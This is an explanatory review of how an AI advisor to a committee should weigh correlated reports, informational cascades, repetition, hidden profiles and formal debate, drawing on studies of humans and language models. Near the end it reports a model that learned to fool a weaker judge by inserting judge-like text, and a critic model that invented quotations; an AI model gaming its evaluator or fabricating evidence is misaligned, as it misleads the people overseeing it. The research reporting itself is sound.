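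Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use a model of this kind to calculate how much support dependent reports give a claim. They measure dependence by the correlation between the reports' errors, which is about 0.3 in the technician example. In their model, dependence affects this support only when all the reports agree. If two of the three members say "defective" and the other says "sound", together the reports support a defect exactly as much as one report of "defective" would, whether or not they are independent.

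A simpler formula covers numerical estimates, such as three measurements of the length of a crack. If the errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance, and r is the correlation between any two of them, then:

k reports are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)r] independent reports

Shao and colleagues take this formula from a 1985 paper by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of one estimate. The average of k estimates with correlation r has a variance of v × [1 + (k − 1)r]/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. Three reports are worth three independent ones when r is 0, and only one when r is 1. When r is 0.3, they are worth 1.9, slightly more than the 1.7 for yes-or-no reports. Using the formula for the bridge would therefore give a credence of 0.58 instead of 0.55.

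Under the formula, any number of reports together are worth less than 1/r independent ones, or about 3.3 when r is 0.3. The technician example also has a limit. Even if a hundred members had all asked the technician, their reports could at most establish what the technician thinks. That opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.75/0.25), so the credence could never rise above 0.56.

### When later speakers follow earlier ones

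Members who arrive with independent information can still give reports that depend on one another during the meeting. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can happen even if everyone reasons well, and called it an informational cascade.

Suppose each member has looked at the bridge alone and formed an impression that is right 65% of the time. Before looking, they all considered a defect as likely as not. They speak in turn, and each gives only a verdict. The first speaker reports their own impression. If the second speaker's impression differs, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume they also report their own. Now suppose the first two say "defective" but the third member thought the bridge looked sound. Two impressions outweigh one, so the third should also say "defective". The fourth member knows the third would have said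 this whatever they saw, and so learns nothing from the third's verdict. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also says "defective" regardless of their own impression, as does everyone after that.

Ten members might therefore call the bridge defective one after another, though their speeches contain only two impressions. An advisor that starts with a 0.30 probability of a defect should move to 0.60. If it mistook the speeches for ten independent reports, it would move above 0.99.

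Cascades can also be wrong. The first two speakers are both mistaken 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). If they disagree, their verdicts cancel and the next two speakers are in the same position as the first two. Over a long line of speakers, the group settles on the wrong verdict about 22% of the time. More speakers don't help, because once a cascade starts, people's verdicts no longer reveal their own impressions.

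This process depends on members giving verdicts without their observations. If the third member says, "I would go along with the others, but the deck looked sound to me," that impression enters the transcript and the next speaker can use it. An advisor that hears several matching verdicts should find out what each member saw before the meeting. It should also pay extra attention to anyone who disagrees with the others, like the junior engineer who contradicts the director.

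### How people respond to repetition

People often give repeated claims more weight than they deserve. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the experiment that began this research. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked college students to rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions and others appeared only once. The students rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and usually explain it by fluency, meaning that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. Later studies found the effect even for claims that contradicted what people already knew.

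Repetition can also make an opinion seem more widely shared. In 2007 Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues reported six experiments in which people heard an opinion from a member of a group. When one member repeated the opinion, people judged it more common in the group, even if they knew the same person had said it each time. A committee could therefore come to believe that "several people" are worried about the deck after hearing one person mention it three times.

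Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people correct for shared sources when they have all the information needed to do so. Participants estimated an unknown number from several computer-generated signals. Some saw four independent signals. Others saw one signal directly and each of the other three only as an average with the first. Simply averaging these four figures gives the first signal 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Many participants made mistakes of this kind, which economists call correlation neglect. Most had the mathematical skill to avoid it, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals improved their estimates considerably.

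Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel call this error persuasion bias in a 2003 theoretical paper, which works out what happens when people in a network make it in every conversation. People in the model treat everything they hear as new, including their own earlier opinions when others repeat them back. Their influence depends on their connections as well as on what they know. If the works director talks to most of the committee before the meeting, the advisor may hear the director's opinion from five different speakers. The advisor would have to correct for this even if it had no bias of its own, because the members' biases have already shaped the transcript.

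### A wrong answer without a speaker

Many experiments show that language models abandon right answers when a group of people or other models endorses a wrong one, which researchers often call conformity. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, point out that the prompts in these experiments both mention a group and state the wrong answer several times. To separate these two factors, Hu and Qu removed the group from the prompt.

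Hu and Qu asked six models questions from seven sets that covered science, general knowledge and logic. They then asked again after inserting six lines that all gave the same answer. When that answer was wrong, it was the wrong option that the model had rated most probable. In the bare version, each line said only "The answer is X". Other versions attributed the lines to numbered people, to named people who sounded fairly sure, or to a panel of expert professors. Two controls gave no answer.

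| Text before the second answer | Right answers abandoned when the lines were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the lines were right |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check (no answer asserted) | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders (no answer asserted) | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six bare assertions | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Six numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Six named people | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Panel of six experts | 79.4% | 78.4% |

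Most of the apparent conformity remained when the assertions had no speaker. Attributing them to numbered people made them slightly less effective, while attributing them to an expert panel added about 13 points. The expert title had an effect of its own, as the specialist label did in Tang and Lin's tests, but here it was smaller than the effect of the assertion itself. The models also followed right and wrong assertions about equally often, so they showed almost no ability to tell which ones should change their answer.

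In further controls, rewording each line barely changed the rate (65.9%). When the lines asserted an option that didn't exist, such as E in a question with options A to D, the rate fell to 15.2%, so the models weren't just copying any letter they saw. In a separate test on two models, describing the same lines as an unrelated random string lowered the rate from 97% to 52%. Hu and Qu conclude that models treat an assertion as evidence and give it more weight when it looks like evidence.

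This probably explains much of the effect, but some of their other results suggest that the inserted text also disrupts the models. Even when all six bare lines endorsed the model's own right answer, it abandoned that answer 25.7% of the time, far more often than after a request to double-check. When two of the models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list, bare assertions changed 75.4% of right answers, but asking again without an assertion changed almost half. An advisor's situation is closer to this version, where the assertion added about 27 points instead of 56.

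The result is also weaker evidence about repetition than it first appears. Hu and Qu varied the number of lines for two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A single unattributed line changed 91.6% of right answers, while six identical lines changed only 74.7%, perhaps because six copies look like a glitch. When named speakers made the claim, one speaker changed 51.3% of right answers, three changed 68.6% and six changed 62.7%, all less than the single unattributed line.

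All six models are small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and old by late 2026 standards. They also couldn't reason before answering, because Hu and Qu took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters. But the experiment reveals a problem with the usual test for group pressure. If an advisor changes its recommendation after five members say "close it", an observer can't attribute the change to the five members without knowing whether one anonymous sentence would also have changed it.

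When Hu and Qu asked the models to justify changing their answers after bare assertions, 95% of the explanations discussed the subject of the question, and only 1.4% mentioned that the model had reconsidered its answer.

### Does another copy add anything?

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested exact repetition more directly. Nine open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved arithmetic problems after seeing the same wrong calculator report one, two, four or eight times in a row. The researchers measured how far the reports moved the log odds of the wrong result against the right one. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so eight independent reports should move the log odds eight times as far as one.

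In eight of the nine models, eight copies of a message had an effect between 18% smaller and 12% larger than the effect of one. In Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, the effect was about 27% larger. Most of these models therefore largely discounted exact repeats, as a reasoner should. A second message that was not an identical copy had a further effect, though less than it would have had alone.

But the models didn't necessarily weigh the report well. A single copy multiplied the odds in favour of the wrong result by more than a million in every model. Some shift makes sense because a calculator is normally reliable, but once the first report has nearly settled the matter, discounting the next seven makes little practical difference.

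Repeating a report can have a much larger effect when the model is still unsure after reading it once. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a test in which models read false news reports about invented people and could answer "true", "false" or "unsure". Phi4, a small model from Microsoft, accepted the lie 33% of the time after one report and 96% of the time after three identical copies. For Gemini Pro, the rate rose from 11% to 59%. The models had no other information about these people, and most of their answers after one report were "unsure". This may explain why three copies had a large effect here but little effect in the arithmetic test, where the models could work out the result themselves.

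The bus driver's story is more like the news reports, because the advisor can't check it and hearing it once doesn't show whether it is true. The member also probably won't use the same words each time. Gemini Pro accepted a lie every time when three reports of it were worded differently, so an advisor that discounts exact repeats may still count a retold story as new evidence. Llama 3.2, however, was more convinced by identical copies than by reworded ones.

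A note explaining that all the reports reprinted one wire story helped some models but not others. It didn't significantly change how Phi4 and Llama 3.2 responded. With the note, Gemini Flash accepted the lie 79% of the time after three copies and 20% of the time after ten. Both sets of copies gave only as much evidence as one report, so Gemini Flash should have treated them alike.

Bouleimen and colleagues tested whether models show the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer after seeing it repeatedly. Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five news feeds, with one statement appearing in all five. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, and in separate runs for importance, sentiment or interest. Gemma-3-4B showed something like the human effect, since repetition raised its truth ratings in particular. Repetition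 raised all of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, which looks more like a general preference for familiar material. Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated statements as slightly truer but gave them lower ratings in other respects, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change. A committee therefore can't assume that its advisor either has or lacks the human bias.

### Standing alone against a group

Every member of a committee may oppose an AI advisor's recommendation. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied a similar situation in debates among three models, using combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered a question, read the others' answers and reasoning, and answered again, for two rounds. Models were most likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when neither of the other two agreed with them, and less likely to do so the more peers agreed.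 The size of this effect varied widely between models and types of question.

An advisor that disagrees with everyone else sometimes has good reason to change its mind. Suppose three advisors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the other two both disagree with the first, the first has only a 25% chance of being right and should switch. Some of these switches will be harmful revisions, but more of them will correct errors. Question difficulty may also explain part of the pattern in the debates. When only one model has the right answer, the question is probably hard, and that model is likely to be less sure of its answer.

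Still, the models in these debates changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On a test of general knowledge, the majority vote of a team of one Llama and two weaker Mistral models scored 40% before the debate and 28% after it. Some teams improved, including the team with one of each model, which rose from 58% to 63% on the same test. Telling the models that they would earn points only for correct answers did not significantly reduce the harmful changes.

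Independence is also a poor assumption for groups of models. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that larger, more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when the models come from different companies. A committee that checks its advisor's recommendation with three other AI systems may therefore get much less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

### Telling a model to count each source once

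One remedy for double counting is to instruct the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on four recent models. Each test case had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, each of which issued three reports that were individually 65% reliable. The prompt gave the starting probability, the source of every report and the exact dependence between reports from the same source, so each case had one correct credence against which the researchers could measure the model's error. Each model answered 2,976 cases with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source.

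The table shows how the instruction changed the average squared error. A positive number means that the model became less accurate.

| Model | Reports from a source independent | Reports from a source identical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.014 | −0.003 (could be chance) |

Without the instruction, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct credence in all but one or two of the 2,976 cases. With it, they were less accurate because they followed it perfectly. When the reports were independent, following the instruction meant discarding two thirds of the evidence. An increase of 0.044 in squared error corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. In the bridge example, an advisor that followed this instruction would stay at 0.44 after three independent reports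 instead of moving to 0.73.

Haiku 5.5 made the error the instruction is meant to correct. It counted three identical reports as about 2.9 independent ones, even though the prompt specified that they were dependent. An advisor that did this would put the chance of a defect at 0.72 after reading three copies of one email. The instruction therefore made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability. The instruction made it somewhat more accurate with independent reports, though Luna rarely followed the rule. The two models that did well reasoned briefly before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the difference.

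Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note. It said that a copy adds no information but separate reports from one source may add some, and it warned against giving them too much or too little weight. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models. However, with identical reports, it improved Haiku less than a tenth as much as the strict instruction did.

These results come from unusually favourable conditions, because the models were given figures that nobody states in a meeting, such as the correlation between two members' errors. In a follow-up, the researchers withheld the exact settings and described the dependence only in words. Opus 5.5 then matched the correct credence in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 with full information. Even a model that calculates almost perfectly needs to know how the reports are related, and a transcript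 seldom shows this. In the bridge example, the advisor would have to ask the three members whether they had read the same email, spoken to the same technician or gone to look for themselves.

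## What do the arguments voiced in a meeting leave out?

An AI advisor can correctly weigh everything said in a meeting and still give bad advice, because what members say is a biased sample of what they know. Suppose the city's accountant remembers that last year's painters charged extra for patching rust on the bridge's supports, but thinks of this as a billing matter and doesn't mention it. Experiments on human groups show that omissions follow a pattern, which can hide the better option from everyone in the room. Random omissions would leave the advisor with less information but wouldn't bias its advice in any particular direction.

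### Three candidates for student president

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four university students meet to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. Other students had rated the points beforehand, and by their ratings A was the best candidate when all the information was considered.

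In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, the researchers divided the facts so that each member received only some of them. Each number in the table stands for one fact.

| | Good points of A | Bad points of A | Good points of B | Bad points of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 and 2 | all four | all four | 1 |
| Member 2 | 3 and 4 | all four | all four | 2 |
| Member 3 | 5 and 6 | all four | all four | 3 |
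| Member 4 | 7 and 8 | all four | all four | 4 |
| Whole group | all eight | all four | all four | all four |

Each member saw two good points and four bad points about A, and four good points and one bad point about B. B therefore looked better to each of them, although together they had enough information to see that A was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. They call a fact shared if every member has it before the discussion, and unshared if only one does.

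The students read their descriptions, privately named a favourite, handed the descriptions back and wrote down what they remembered. They then discussed the candidates and chose one as a group. The researchers had warned them that other members might have different information.

When everyone had read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. With the facts divided as in the table, 24% chose A and 71% chose B. Stasser and Titus also tried a version that split the members' first preferences between B and C, expecting the disagreement to bring out more facts, but only 12% of those groups chose A. Across both versions with divided facts, seven groups chose A, and all seven had started with at least two members who preferred it. After the discussion, students with divided facts recalled more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known from the start. They did not recall significantly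 more of its bad points, which they could have learned from each other.

Many later experiments found the same thing. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, which covered 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members had all the information. But in Sharika and colleagues' own task, choosing a new professor, 23 of 44 groups found the best candidate.

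Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups. They measured the bias towards shared facts as a correlation and found it was 0.69, where a value near 0 would mean groups spent equal time on shared and unshared facts. Groups that exchanged more unshared information also performed better. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that groups of three talked mostly about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

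### Why groups talk about what everyone knows

Part of the explanation is that a fact four people know has four chances to come up, while a fact only one person knows has one. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the shared fact comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) and the unshared one 30% of the time.

For the groups in the table, an average discussion would bring out 2.4 of A's eight good points and 3.0 of its four bad ones, compared with 3.0 of B's good points and 1.2 of its bad ones. An advisor that gave each of these points its correct weight would recommend B, even though no member is biased or hiding anything. On average, the discussion would favour A only if members mentioned more than about two thirds of what they knew.

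Stasser and Titus add that people more easily remember facts that fit their preference and feel that others expect them to argue for it, which makes the sample more one-sided. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians hypothetical cases to diagnose, and shared facts came up earlier and more often than unshared ones.

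A group may still miss the best option after its members have shared every fact. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people one member's information about some job candidates, and then the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. The participants still hardly ever found the best candidate, apparently because their first preference affected how they judged the new facts. An AI advisor that recommends an option early could have a similar problem, since the models that He and colleagues studied tended to move further towards their initial positions as they reasoned.

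### Why groups move to extremes

After a discussion, a group often holds a more extreme version of the view most of its members started with. Psychologists call this group polarisation. In 1977 Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur set out an explanation called persuasive arguments theory, in which people shift because they hear good arguments that are new to them.

Stasser and Titus illustrate the theory with a group of three and eleven equally convincing arguments. In the bridge case, there might be seven arguments for closing it and four against. All three members know the four arguments against and four of those for closing. Each also knows one more argument for closing that the others haven't heard. Everyone starts with five arguments for closing and four against, and after a complete exchange everyone has seven for and four against.

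Suppose the arguments are independent, and each argument for closing multiplies the odds of a defect by 1.5 while each argument against divides them by 1.5. From a prior probability of 0.30, each member puts the probability of a defect at 0.39 before the meeting and 0.59 after it. The group is right to end up more worried than any member was at the start.

The advisor, by contrast, learns each of the eleven arguments only when somebody voices it. If the members now favour closing, they may voice all seven arguments for it and none of the four against. The advisor's credence would then be 0.88, far above the 0.59 that all eleven would justify, even though it made no mistake with any argument it heard.

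Psychologists also have a rival explanation, social comparison, in which people see which way the group leans and shift that way to compare well with the others. Such a shift adds no new evidence. The advisor can check for this by asking whether members heard new arguments as they grew more confident.

Burnstein and Vinokur assumed that unshared arguments mostly favour the side that is already popular. In a hidden profile, they favour the other side. If each member knew three arguments for closing and four against, a complete exchange could leave them all with seven for and four against, and the group should reverse its view. The theory predicts that it would, but only if members voice the arguments.

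### What silence is worth

Silence about a fact is weak evidence when nobody has asked about it. Suppose the advisor's credence that the bridge is defective is again 0.39, just below the threshold for closing it. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that a committee member has seen rust on the supports if the bridge is defective, and a 10% chance if it is sound. If that member, having seen rust, would mention it unprompted 30% of the time, the probability of hearing nothing about it is 85% for a defective bridge and 97% for a sound one. The silence therefore lowers the advisor's credence only to 0.36.

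Suppose the advisor asks whether anyone has seen rust, and a member who has would say so 95% of the time. A "yes" would raise the advisor's credence to 0.76, and a "no" from everyone would lower it to 0.27. In the units used for the two mistakes, asking cuts the expected harm from 1.17 to 0.73. Changing the recommendation now would reduce it by almost nothing, because the advisor's credence is so close to the threshold.

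For a similar reason, one-sided speeches are weak evidence, as the jump to 0.88 shows. If an advisor has heard seven arguments for closing the bridge and none against, it should ask the members for the best reason to keep the bridge open before relying on the count.

### A model that prompts and summarises

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a model that doesn't know the answer can help people solve a hidden profile. They recruited 414 people online and formed 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The candidates had ratings of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings.

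Each member saw four attributes that the whole group shared and two that nobody else saw. Each member's six attributes favoured a different candidate. The groups discussed the choice by text for at least five minutes, and then each member voted. Members earned a bonus if all three voted for the best candidate.

A third of the groups had no help. In the rest, GPT-5 followed the chat and scored three actions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by arguing for a rival to the group's favourite. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote the message for that action. Some of these groups had one facilitator that wrote to everybody, and in others each member had a private one. The model could get the candidates' ratings only from what people wrote in the chat.

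| | No model | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Unshared facts mentioned about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 (could be chance) | 2.3 |
| Repetition of shared facts, compared with no model | – | 52% less | 38% less (could be chance) |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate, compared with no model | – | 57% more | 59% more |

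The improvement in decisions is large, but its true size is uncertain because there were so few groups. By contrast, in an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a model's help led people to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

Some of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as right only if it chose the best candidate unanimously, and groups with a model were much more likely to be unanimous, whether or not they were right. If two members chose the best candidate and the third disagreed, the group counted as wrong. A model that persuaded the third member would raise the score without helping anyone discover anything, and a committee that decides by majority would have chosen that candidate anyway.

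The private messages in particular seem to have worked this way. Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had enough information by the end to identify the best candidate. At least two members did in 23 groups with a shared facilitator, 18 groups with no model and only 13 groups with private messages. In 15 of the 26 groups that succeeded with private messages, at most one member had enough information. There is better evidence that the shared facilitator spread facts, and its users also rated it higher on nearly every question about usefulness.

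The experiment supports the idea that an AI system can help by drawing out information, but it didn't compare this with recommending an option. The shared facilitator also had an unusual advantage, because its instructions listed which attributes each member had information about. A committee's advisor would have to guess this from job titles, for instance by assuming that the engineer has probably seen the sensor's log. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than teams in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict.

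### When all the members are models

Language models working in groups also fail to share what they know. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave 65 hidden-profile tasks to groups of three or four copies of the same model. The copies voted, exchanged two rounds of short messages and voted again. A separate copy also made each decision after reading the transcript, all the facts, or only the question and options. The copy that read the transcript was in much the same position as an AI advisor.

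| Share of decisions that were right | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's majority vote | 23.6% | 31.8% | 24.6% |
| Reader of the transcript | 22.1% | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Reader with no notes | 33.8% | 36.9% | 35.9% |
| Reader with all the facts | 70.3% | 61.5% | 89.7% |

All three models did worse with the transcript than with no notes, though for Llama the difference was small. Members stated less than 3% of the unshared facts in full. That count missed paraphrases, but the readers' poor results also suggest that the transcripts lacked the facts they needed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is much newer than the other two models and did very well when given all the facts, but its groups did no better than the other models' groups, at least with its reasoning mode off.

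Imel and colleagues then changed the instructions for the first round of messages and measured how often a reader of the new transcript chose correctly.

| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 30.3% |
| Write a full, careful reply | 38.5% | 31.3% |
| Don't recommend an option yet | 40.5% | 22.6% |
| State your evidence before recommending | 55.9% | 35.9% |
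| State your evidence and don't recommend yet | 59.0% | 28.2% |

Stating evidence first helped Llama a great deal, much more than writing a fuller reply did. Qwen's gain of 5.6 points could be due to chance. The experiment does not explain why the two models differed, and the researchers did not try the instruction on DeepSeek's model. A chair could easily ask members to say what they have seen before they say what they would choose, but this result is weak evidence that doing so would work in every group.

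Another possible remedy is to favour facts that only one member mentions. Imel and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 60 invented decisions, such as which company should supply a hospital's scanners. They scripted discussions that included every fact, varied which facts were shared, and used the rule to choose which ones to keep in a short set of notes. When the unshared facts supported the right option and the shared ones supported a wrong one, keeping the rarest facts led the language models Qwen and Llama to the right choice at least 90% of the time. In the opposite arrangement, the models were right only 18% to 40% of the time. Across all the arrangements, the rule did no better than keeping facts at random. The advisor should therefore try to bring unshared facts into the discussion, but then weigh them like any others.

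The notes also listed who had stated each fact, and the models gave more weight to facts with several names attached. This was a mistake, because the researchers had given those facts to everyone. When the notes contained all the facts in a classic hidden profile, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points.

### From planted facts to real committees

In all these experiments, a researcher decides which option is best and then divides the facts that show it among the group's members. The results measure how badly groups do when they face a hidden profile, but not how often real committees face one. If the unshared facts favour the same option as the shared ones, a committee can overlook them and still choose well. Hidden profiles are also hard to count outside the laboratory, because minutes don't record facts that nobody mentioned.

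A real committee has some advantages over a group of strangers. Its members usually know who the engineer is, and they can adjourn to check something. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, groups had to identify the culprit in a criminal case. When each member held unique clues, groups that included people who knew each other were more likely to succeed than groups of strangers.

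Other differences probably make the problem worse. Many committee decisions have no answer that can be shown to be correct. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a stronger bias towards shared facts in such cases (0.86, against 0.62 when an answer could be shown to be correct), though the higher figure comes from only four studies. They also found that teams shared less information when their members differed from one another or couldn't reach the right answer alone. A committee of an engineer, an accountant and a councillor has both features, and it has the most to gain from sharing.

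Real members may also have reasons to withhold facts. The works director may not want to discuss a delayed repair. But removing such motives doesn't solve the problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment in which members had the same aims and were paid for good decisions, and the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

The bias towards shared facts is likely to carry over to real committees, because it arises whenever some facts are more widely known than others, and the physicians showed it too. The 24-point gain from a model's help is less certain to carry over, because the people in that experiment had no reason to hide anything and all three had a financial interest in agreeing on the right answer.

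## Do formal debate rules help the better argument win?

Formal debate gives someone the job of raising objections, which committee members often leave unspoken when that job is nobody's. In the debates that AI researchers have studied since 2018, two debaters argue for different answers, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and a judge picks the winner. These rules have helped some judges find the right answer, mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, but they do much less to protect judges from clever presentation.

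### Why honesty should win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't check directly. Two copies of a model state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Only the winner earns a reward, so each copy learns to attack errors in the other's case. After training, developers can use the model's answers without running debates.

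The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge can settle questions far beyond their own ability. For example, suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which the judge can't count. The debater must also say how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then splits that half the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

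In complexity theory, a judge who works in polynomial time (roughly, fast enough to be practical) can check proposed answers to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, because people and real models don't debate perfectly.

### Rules that change what the judge hears

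Alternating speeches give the second speaker the advantage of choosing each move after seeing the opponent's. In Irving and colleagues' main experiment, an honest debater and a lying one took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit, and a program acting as judge had to identify the digit from those pixels. The honest debater won 81.5% of games when it went second and 67.4% when it went first. The program saw the finished set of pixels without their order, so primacy and recency can't explain the gap.

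The gap shrank to three points when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. That rule also raised the honest debater's average from 74.4% to 88.9%. The program was right 59.4% of the time when it was given six random pixels and no debaters.

Simultaneous speeches remove the second speaker's advantage, because both sides write each speech after reading only the earlier rounds. But a false claim in the last round goes unanswered. Another solution is to hold the debate a second time with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading.

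Quoted evidence gives the judge something to rely on besides the debaters' word. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested a format in which debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, and the judge could ask questions. Earlier debates of one or two turns on the same kind of reading question had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. The longer format helped when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

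A judge can also decide too early. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one side proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided after the opening proposals might choose Bali without thinking of the passport, and one who decided after the objection would choose Alaska without knowing about the express service. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Organisers can still ask for the judge's opinion along the way. If every new speech reverses that opinion until the end, the debate has not settled the question.

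### From hidden texts to trained debaters

The early successes came from debates in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The stronger model judges reached 75.6% accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. The study also tested consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

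Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported less encouraging results later in 2024, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently produce more accurate answers than the judge gave alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains that debate could lower accuracy in this setting if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

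Those experiments used models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model argued alone, it learned to fool the judge, and eventually almost all its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or a critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When it faced a critic that was rewarded more the less the judge believed the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

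The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge mistook length for quality. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the other side had misread the problem. Giving the other side a rebuttal then raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached without one. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage. A rebuttal seems to matter most when the judge can't check the argument alone.

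### Persuasive tricks in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can judge a debate when one side uses manipulative rhetoric. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused a plausible innocent suspect. Both models gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, using only facts from the story, which the judges had not read.

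The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal so that they kept returning to the opening point, used impressive jargon, relied on a logical fallacy, or were longer. They kept only rewrites that moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so these debates are not typical of everyday rhetoric. The longer versions also contained an extra reason and supporting facts, so the judges may have had good grounds to find them stronger.

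Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. They chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used the manipulation, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The average shift towards the manipulating side was half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points, though the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to confirm that any of them works on its own.

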